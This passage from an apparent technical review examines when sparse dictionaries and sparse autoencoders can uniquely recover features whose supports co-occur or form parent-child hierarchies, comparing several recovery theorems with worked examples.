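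The parent passes if it is sometimes active without the child. It can pass even if it is never active alone. If it is always accompanied by one of two children, the samples lie in two planes, one for each child, and if the values vary enough to fill the planes, they intersect along the parent's direction. But if all values are 1, the samples are only the two points Aₚ + A₁ and Aₚ + A₂, and a two-column dictionary describes them without a parent.

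In a soft hierarchy, the child also has the singleton intersection property, because some samples contain it without its parent. The property depends only on whether such samples ever occur, so it doesn't matter for uniqueness whether they make up 20% of the child's samples or 0.1%. Lift, by contrast, hardly changes between a parent that is present in 99.9% of the child's samples and one that is always present. If the hierarchies measured in Gemma are as soft as they look, and absorption isn't causing the apparent softness, most of them don't create the ambiguity that a strict hierarchy does.

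### Testing a candidate column

Garfinkle and Hillar assume very little about the values, which is why they need so many samples. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan make the usual assumptions that the values have random signs and are independent once the support is fixed. Under these assumptions, a polynomial number of samples is enough.

The method starts with a unit vector z as a guess for a column and computes the histogram of |⟨z, y⟩| over many samples y. If z is a true column, the values are near 0 when its feature is absent and around 1 or more when it is present. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, interference typically shifts the values by about 0.16, leaving a clear gap between the two groups. The test accepts z if almost no samples fall in the gap and a reasonable share lie above it. Averaging the samples for which ⟨z, y⟩ is at least ½ then gives a more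 accurate estimate of the column.

Showing that a false candidate fails is harder. Suppose first that z has only small inner products with the columns. Then ⟨z, y⟩ is a sum of many small terms with random signs. When the sum is near 1, reversing the signs of a random third of the terms brings it to about ⅓, which is in the gap. The sample with the reversed signs is just as likely as the original, so a false candidate of this kind that produces values near 1 also produces values in the gap.

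If a candidate z has large inner products with a few columns, their contributions might always sum to nearly 0 or 1. To rule out such a candidate, the data must include samples with one of these features and none of the others. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan therefore assume that for every feature i and every set T of other features, up to a maximum size, a non-negligible share of samples contains i and nothing from T. The maximum size grows as a power of log m. Independent features easily meet this *absence condition*. If each is active in 1% of samples, 82% of the samples containing i contain none of 20 given others.

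Under this condition, the data determine the dictionary even when k is within logarithmic factors of n. The proof runs the test on a fine mesh of unit vectors. The number of vectors grows exponentially with n, so this method is impractical.

A strict child fails the absence condition when T contains only its parent. Some features that satisfy the singleton intersection property also fail the absence condition. For instance, a feature for jazz might always occur with either a music feature or a biography feature, but not always with the same one. Neither is in every jazz sample, so the singleton intersection property holds. But every jazz sample has at least one of them, so the absence condition fails when T contains both. Every feature in the 100 × 100 grid also fails when T contains one other feature from its row and one from its column.

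### Requiring every triple to co-occur

When all values are +1 or −1, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan can replace the absence condition with a requirement that every three features be active together in at least a small share of samples.

The reason is that a few false candidates can pass the histogram test. Suppose two features always fire together, and z has an inner product of ½ with each of their columns, A₁ and A₂, and almost 0 with every other column. Then ⟨z, y⟩ is always close to 0, 1 or −1, and z passes. As a second check, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan average the samples for which ⟨z, y⟩ is near 1. For a true column, the average has a length of about 1 because the other features cancel. For the false candidate, it is close to A₁ + A₂, which has a length of about 1.4. They reject any candidate whose average is longer than 1.1.

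A candidate might also have inner products of ½ with three or four columns, but not more, because the squares of a unit vector's inner products with a few nearly orthogonal columns add up to at most about 1. If it has three, a sample that contains all three features gives ±½ or ±1½, and neither value fits the histogram of a true column. The triple condition ensures that such samples exist.

A strict hierarchy can satisfy this condition because it never requires a feature to be absent. The child and parent need only occur occasionally with each of the other features. Two features that always fire together can also satisfy it. In the example at the start of this report, such a pair could not be distinguished from its normalised sum and difference, but that alternative has coefficients of ±√2. It is excluded here because every column has length 1 and every coefficient is ±1.

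Mutually exclusive siblings fail the condition because no sample contains both. This is a serious restriction in language. A word can't start with two different letters, so any triple that includes two first-letter features is missing. Even without exclusions, covering every triple takes many samples. With 10,000 features there are about 167 billion triples, and a sample with 100 active features contains about 162,000 of them, so seeing each triple once would take at least a million samples.

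Both of Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's conditions also depend on random signs. If coefficients are non-negative, flipping a sign gives a sample that cannot occur, and the other features' contributions no longer cancel in the averages.

### Two dictionaries for the same data

To show that occurring together in pairs would not be enough, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan construct two dictionaries that no method can tell apart. Take four orthogonal unit vectors A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄, and define

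- B₁ = ½(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄)
- B₂ = ½(A₁ + A₂ − A₃ − A₄)
- B₃ = ½(A₁ − A₂ − A₃ + A₄)
- B₄ = ½(A₁ − A₂ + A₃ − A₄)

These are also orthogonal unit vectors. Suppose exactly two of the four features are active in every sample, with all six pairs equally likely and the active values +1 or −1 at random. The table gives each possible sum and difference of two A columns in terms of the B columns.

| Active pair | Sum | Difference |
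|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂ | B₁ + B₂ | B₃ + B₄ |
| A₁, A₃ | B₁ + B₄ | B₂ + B₃ |
| A₁, A₄ | B₁ + B₃ | B₂ + B₄ |
| A₂, A₃ | B₁ − B₃ | B₂ − B₄ |
| A₂, A₄ | B₁ − B₄ | B₂ − B₃ |
| A₃, A₄ | B₁ − B₂ | B₄ − B₃ |

These and their negatives make up 24 equally likely samples. Each sample combines two columns of either dictionary with coefficients of ±1, and each pair of B columns also appears equally often. The two dictionaries therefore produce identical data with the same sparsity, the same coefficient values and the same distribution of supports. A third dictionary does too. Its columns are ½(−A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄) and the three others with the single minus sign in a different place.

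Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan extend this construction to a larger dictionary by combining many randomly rotated blocks of this kind, each with its own alternative. With 25 blocks, at least 2²⁵ (about 34 million) dictionaries fit equally well.

B₁ passes the histogram test, since its inner product with every sample is 0, 1 or −1. It also passes the length check, because the samples with an inner product of 1 average to exactly B₁. A sample with three active features would rule it out, but there are none.

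These features show that weak dependence does not guarantee a unique dictionary. Each is active in half of the samples and each pair in a sixth, so every pair has a lift of ⅔. The parent and child in the running example have a lift of 100, but the data determine both of their directions when their values are ±1.

The four features satisfy the singleton intersection property, since A₁ is the only feature common to the three pairs that contain it. But Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the values within each support to vary. Here the pair A₁ and A₂ produces only four vectors, on two lines. If the magnitudes varied freely, these samples would fill the plane of A₁ and A₂. No two of the B columns span that plane, so the tie would disappear. Fixed magnitudes help identify a strict child when signs are random, but in this example they make the rival possible.

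### Unmet conditions and real ties

The data are provably ambiguous in the four-vector example and in the hierarchy with fixed positive values. Failing one of the conditions above is much weaker evidence of ambiguity, because a dictionary can fail all three and still be unique.

Suppose a parent is sometimes active alone and has two mutually exclusive children, with orthogonal directions and values of ±1. Both children fail the singleton intersection property and the absence condition because of the parent, and the triple condition fails because the siblings never occur together. We can still test each candidate z by checking whether its inner product with every sample has size 0 or 1. A sample with the parent alone gives |⟨z, Aₚ⟩|. If this is 1, z is the parent's direction. If it is 0, each sample that contains a child gives the size of z's inner product with that child's column, which must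 also be 0 or 1. The three true directions are the only candidates that pass this test.

| Supports and values | Singleton intersection | Absence condition | Every triple co-occurs | Unique dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft hierarchy, ±1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict hierarchy, ±1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict hierarchy with exclusive siblings, ±1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Strict hierarchy, always 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
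| Two of four features, ±1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 100 × 100 grid, varied values | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The table assumes that any other features are independent of the ones described. None of the three conditions matches the last column, and the two strict hierarchies without siblings differ only in their values. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers non-negative values but not strict hierarchies.

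A unique dictionary may also be only slightly better than the alternatives. Suppose the positive coefficients in a strict hierarchy average 1 and vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The child's direction is then identifiable from the covariance. But a single column along Aₚ + A꜀ still accounts for 99.5% of the squared length of samples where the child is active, using one active feature instead of the true dictionary's two. With the same variation in the four-vector example, the B columns reconstruct 99.5% of the squared length using two features per sample. The SAEs that Luo and colleagues trained on Qwen explain 99% of the variance in its activations, so they leave twice as much unexplained as either of these wrong dictionaries.

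## Recovery guarantees that allow correlated supports

Uniqueness doesn't tell us how to find the dictionary, and running the histogram test on a fine mesh of directions is impractical. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan instead compute a much shorter list of candidates from the samples. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time even when most supports are arbitrary, as long as a few are close to random.

### The semirandom model

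A small fraction β of the samples have random supports that are τ-negatively correlated, with each feature active with probability about k/m. An adversary sees these supports and then chooses the supports of all the other samples, which can be any sets of at most k features. The adversary does not choose the coefficients, which remain independent and symmetric around zero, and the samples are not labeled as random or adversarial.

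In the semirandom model, the adversary's extra samples can in principle only help, because the random samples already determine the dictionary. Older moment methods fail anyway, because they average over all samples and that average mostly reflects the adversary's choices. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan note that one sum-of-squares method tolerates a small fraction of arbitrary samples, even with arbitrary coefficients, but in the semirandom model the adversary's samples can make up 99.9% or more of the data.

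### Candidates from weighted averages

The algorithm picks an odd number of reference samples, at least 15, and computes a weighted average over a large set of samples y:

v = E[⟨u₁, y⟩⟨u₂, y⟩ ⋯ ⟨u₁₅, y⟩ y].

Suppose all 15 reference samples contain feature i with a positive sign and have little else in common. Each inner product is close to xᵢ if y contains i, and otherwise is only interference, typically about 0.16 for k = 10 and n = 4,096. The product of three such interference terms is about 0.004, but the product of 15 is about 10⁻¹², so samples without feature i contribute almost nothing to the average.

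Now suppose a parent feature p accompanies i in 80% of its samples. Those samples all contribute to the average, but the parent's coefficient is positive in half of them and negative in half, whatever the sign of xᵢ, so its direction cancels and v is a multiple of Aᵢ. Heavy co-occurrence therefore does little harm in the averaged samples, but it matters much more in the reference samples. If just one of the 15 reference samples also contains the parent, the average becomes proportional to Aᵢ ± 0.8Aₚ.

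The algorithm has no information about which reference samples are good, so it tries every set of 15 from a batch and keeps the candidates that pass the histogram test. The random samples guarantee that some sets are good.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove that this procedure, with the reweighting step described below, recovers every column of an incoherent dictionary to any desired accuracy. It needs a number of samples polynomial in n, m, k and 1/β. The sparsity limit is close to √n when m is not much larger than n, and neither this limit nor the accuracy depends on β. If all supports are random (β = 1), a related algorithm raises the sparsity limit to about n^⅔. In 4,096 dimensions, the two limits are 64 and 256, ignoring logarithmic factors.

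However, those factors are enormous. The formal limit divides √n by an expression that includes log²(nm) to the sixteenth power, which is about 10⁴⁰ for n = 4,096 and m = 10,000. The running time is also impractical, because halving β doubles the required batch of reference samples and so multiplies the number of sets of 15 by about 32,000. The theorem shows that recovery is possible in polynomial time with correlated supports, but it gives no guarantee at the size of any real model.

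### Reaching less frequent features

One round of averaging finds only the features that occur at least 1/log m times as often as the most common one. A rarer feature contributes too little to v to stand out from the errors that common ones cause. With m = 10,000 features, log m is about 9, so if the most common feature is active in a quarter of samples, the first round finds those active in more than about 2.7%.

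The algorithm then reweights the samples so that a feature it hasn't found yet becomes the most frequent. It computes the weights with a linear program that uses only the columns recovered so far. Suitable weights should exist because putting all the weight on the random samples would make every feature about equally frequent. The averages remain valid after reweighting because their guarantee allows any distribution of supports in the averaged samples. Only the reference samples need to come from the random portion.

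### How soft a hierarchy must be

In the soft version of the standing pair, the child is active in 5,000 samples per million, and the parent is inactive in 1,000 of those. Considering only this pair, we can assign those 1,000 samples to a random portion with β = 0.1, where the child is active 1% of the time and hardly ever with its parent, as the model requires.

But the supports in the random portion must be close to random for all features at once. Suppose half of the active features in a sample are children, and each lacks its parent 34% of the time, the Gemma average, independently of the others. With 10 active features, all five children lack their parents in about 0.5% of samples, so β could be around 0.005. With 100 active features, all 50 children lack their parents in a fraction 4 × 10⁻²⁴ of samples, so no dataset would contain a random portion. In real data, children probably don't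 lack their parents independently, and unusual text might have many children without their parents at once. The algorithm may also need less than the theorem assumes, since it only has to find 15 suitable reference samples for each child.

A strict hierarchy can't fit the model. P(parent | child) is 1 in every subset of the data, so τ must be at least m/k whichever samples we treat as random. Leaving out other factors, the theorem requires k ≤ √n/τ, which then implies m ≤ √n. This is impossible for an overcomplete dictionary, where m > n.

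We can also check the algorithm on a strict pair with orthogonal directions and values of ±1, ignoring all other features. If 15 reference samples all contain the child, they all contain the parent too. For a sample y that contains both, the inner product with a reference sample is zero unless the two samples agree on whether parent and child have the same sign. So unless all 15 reference samples agree on this, every such y has at least one zero factor. In that case, only samples with the parent alone remain, and v is the parent's direction.

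All 15 agree once in 16,384 random choices. When they do, the average points almost exactly along Aₚ + A꜀ or Aₚ − A꜀, and the histogram test rejects it because samples containing only the parent have an inner product of 0.71 with it. Replacing some reference samples with ones that contain only the parent doesn't help, since the child's weight in v never exceeds the parent's. The algorithm never produces the child's true column as a candidate, although the test would accept it.

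Like the earlier moment methods, this one depends on coefficients having random signs. With non-negative coefficients, the candidate for the soft child is close to A꜀ + 0.8Aₚ, almost 40° from the true direction, even if none of the 15 reference samples contains the parent. Co-occurrence in the arbitrary samples, which can make up nearly all of the data, would then spoil the result.

### An SAE trained by bias adaptation

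Chen and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for an SAE when the coefficients are non-negative. Their training method, *bias adaptation*, has no sparsity penalty. It sets a target for how often each latent should fire, then adjusts the latent's bias to meet it.

The theorem covers a simplified version in which the bias stays fixed and each latent has one direction for both encoding and decoding. The outputs are scaled close to zero, so the latents don't affect each other's training. Each update moves a latent's direction toward a weighted sum of the samples on which that latent fires.

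With enough random starting directions, at least one will be unusually well aligned with any given feature. A strongly negative bias makes this latent fire mainly on samples that contain the feature. If all coefficients are equal, those samples average to

Aᵢ + Σ P(j active | i active) Aⱼ, summing over j ≠ i.

When the directions are nearly orthogonal, the length of the unwanted part is about the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. It is small if feature i co-occurs with many features a little, and large if it co-occurs with one feature all the time. Chen and colleagues prove that after a constant number of updates, every feature has a latent with a cosine close to 1. The main conditions are:

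- Each sample contains at most s active features, where s doesn't grow with m.
- The largest P(j active | i active), over all pairs, is far below 1/√m.
- All features are about equally frequent, up to logarithmic factors, and each is strong in a reasonable share of its samples.
- The feature directions are random.
- If the active features in a sample are equally strong, the SAE has at least about m(1/p)ˢ latents, where p is the fraction of samples on which each latent fires.

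The co-occurrence condition allows substantial correlation when few features are active. With 10,000 features and three active per sample, the cap is 0.01 and each feature's frequency is 0.0003. The cap corresponds to a lift of 33, so two features with a lift of 10 are well below it. But in the standing example, with 100 active features, the average frequency is itself 0.01, and even independent features would fail the condition.

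A single strict pair violates the condition, but unrelated features could still be recovered, because in the average above the pair mainly affects its own two members. For the child, however, the average is Aₚ + A꜀, so a latent that starts exactly on the child's direction moves away from it at the next update. This is a failure of the algorithm and not only of the proof. If the parent's latent fires equally on all of the parent's samples, it moves toward Aₚ + ½A꜀, which is the same 27° error as in the clustering method.

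### The threshold in synthetic data

Chen and colleagues tested the co-occurrence condition on 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three features active per sample and 2,048 latents. With 256 features, the threshold 1/√m is 0.0625. The share of features with a matching latent fell sharply as the largest conditional probability approached this threshold. Below it, many latents aligned closely with a feature and formed a clear peak in the distribution of cosines, which was gone at the threshold. If the features are equally frequent, the threshold corresponds to a lift of only 5.3.

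The result agrees with the theory, but the experiment tests only one value of m, the number of features, so it doesn't show that the threshold scales as 1/√m. A calculation that doesn't depend on m gives almost the same threshold. A sample containing feature i has two other active features, so the probabilities P(j active | i active) add up to 2. If none exceeds 0.0625, their squares add up to at most 0.125. If the feature directions are orthogonal, the average over the feature's samples can then have a cosine with Aᵢ as low as 0.943, just below the 0.946 at which the experiment counts a feature as recovered. Mixing with co-occurring features could therefore explain the drop, at least in the worst case. Repeating the test with more features, but still three active per sample, would distinguish the two explanations.

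The same experiment also succeeds with far fewer latents than the theorem requires, which is about 256 million for p = 0.01. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the interaction between latents, which their proof leaves out. Once one latent has learned a feature, its output removes that feature from the reconstruction error, so other latents are less likely to learn it.

Strict children are also harder to recover because a child is always rarer than its parent. In a test with 384 features, Chen and colleagues made half of them rarer than the rest. Recovery with a single target frequency dropped significantly once the rare half was less than 30% as frequent as the other half. A version with several groups of latents, each with its own target, still found a good portion of the rare features when they were less than 10% as frequent. Using several targets helps with rarity but wouldn't remove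 the parent from the average over the child's samples.

### When the absorbed dictionary satisfies the conditions

Chen and colleagues also prove that their conditions make the features identifiable, but only among dictionaries that satisfy those conditions, including low co-occurrence. This excludes a strict hierarchy, even when it describes the same data as an absorbed dictionary.

The word "short" has its own direction, which seemed to be about eight times as strong as the S direction. If both strengths are fixed, the alternative to the strict hierarchy is a pair of features that never occur together, one along Aₚ for other S-words and one along Aₚ + 8A꜀ for "short". Because their cosine is only 0.12 and their co-occurrence is zero, this description comes close to meeting the conditions on directions and supports, while the hierarchy violates the co-occurrence condition as badly as possible.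 Under the theorem, the absorbed dictionary would therefore be the better candidate for the true dictionary on data like this.

The data can't settle which description is right, so imposing the low co-occurrence condition amounts to choosing one. Whether that choice is correct depends on how the language model uses the two directions. In ablation experiments by Chanin and colleagues, the model relied on the S direction inside the "short" latent, which suggests that the hierarchy is the better description in that case.

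### Other recent theorems about SAEs

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, in the limit of extreme sparsity, an SAE's best solution is unique and recovers the features, provided the SAE has enough latents and no two feature directions have a positive inner product. In this limit, almost every non-zero sample contains only one feature, so the SAE has no co-occurring features to separate. A strict parent-child pair doesn't approach this case as it becomes rarer, because every sample with the child also contains the parent.

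*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two trained SAEs with each other instead of comparing one SAE with the true features. Both SAEs must reconstruct every observation to within a small error ε, and their codes must be the least-squares solution given the set of active latents. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the two dictionaries are nearly the same, as are the two sets of codes. The proof matches each set of latents that fire together in one SAE to a sparse set in the other. It does this by picking k codes that have the same support but point in clearly different directions, so the active latents' values must vary.

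A guarantee of this kind could explain why separate training runs agree, but two SAEs can also agree on a dictionary that contains feature absorption. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between three runs on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and more consistent than SAEs trained with bias adaptation in three of four comparisons. The L1 penalty is also the one under which absorption lowers the loss, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that latents match the features.

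For a strict hierarchy, Levine's proof about two nested features is a negative result, since even the ideal L1 dictionary contains their joint direction.

### Building the tree into the penalty

If features form a tree, we could give the learner the tree. Plascencia traces this idea to Jenatton and colleagues, who in 2011 studied sparse coding with a penalty that makes active coefficients follow a tree. In one version, the penalty is the sum, over all nodes, of the largest coefficient at or below each node. When a child's coefficient is at least as large as its parent's, the parent's adds nothing to the penalty, which removes the usual incentive to switch the parent off.

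We can compare penalties on the running example of a parent and child feature, whose directions are orthogonal and whose coefficients are 1. The child appears in half of the samples that contain the parent. All four dictionaries below reconstruct the data exactly, and the figures are averages over the samples that contain the parent.

| Dictionary | L1 penalty | Tree penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, with the true child below it | 1.50 | 1.50 |
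| Parent, with the joint direction below it | 1.21 | 1.91 |
| Joint direction, with the normalised difference below it | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Parent and joint direction as separate roots | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Under the tree penalty, ordinary absorption (second row) scores worst, but two wrong dictionaries still score better than the true one. The third row is the rival hierarchy from the previous section, whose child marks the absence of the original child. It would score worse than the true dictionary if the original child appeared in less than 41% of the parent's samples. The dictionary in the last row scores better than the true one however common the child is, and it is available whenever the tree has a spare root.

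The method therefore needs a tree of the right shape, and even that isn't always enough. Jenatton and colleagues' guarantees cover how efficiently one can compute the coefficients for a given dictionary and tree, but they don't show that learning a dictionary this way recovers the true one. Plascencia also lists newer SAEs that build a hierarchy into the architecture, including one by Muchane and colleagues, but doesn't report a recovery theorem for any of them.

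### Anchor words

Topic models offer a way to prove recovery without assuming independence. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of word probabilities. An *anchor word* occurs under only one topic. If every topic has an anchor word, the topics can be recovered even if they are strongly correlated.

Let W be the table of word probabilities, with one row per word and one column per topic, and let R hold the average product of the weights of each pair of topics. For two words drawn from the same document, the table of joint probabilities is

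Q = WRWᵀ.

The row of Q for an anchor word is a multiple of one row of RWᵀ. The row for any other word is a non-negative combination of the rows of RWᵀ. If we scale every row of Q to sum to 1, the anchor words' rows become the corners of a shape that contains all the other rows. Finding the corners identifies the anchor words, and the position of each word's row relative to the corners gives the word's probability under each topic.

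Correlation between topics changes R, but the argument only requires R to be invertible. If a topic has weight 1 when present, the block of R for the standing pair has 0.01 and 0.005 on its diagonal and 0.005 elsewhere, which is invertible. A strict hierarchy of topics therefore does not prevent recovery. Given exact probabilities, the method provably recovers W rather than just fitting the data well.

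The argument does not apply to activations in superposition. An anchor for a feature would be a coordinate of the activation that only that feature affects. An overcomplete dictionary has more features than coordinates, so most features in the standing example can't have an anchor, whatever their directions. Feature directions also have both positive and negative entries, whereas the entries of W are probabilities and can't be negative.

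We could instead look for anchor samples, each containing a single feature. If coefficients were non-negative and there were fewer features than dimensions, these samples would be the corners of the data. But 10,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost certainly surround the origin, so their non-negative combinations fill the whole space and leave no corners. A child feature that is active only when its parent is active would have no anchor sample in any case.
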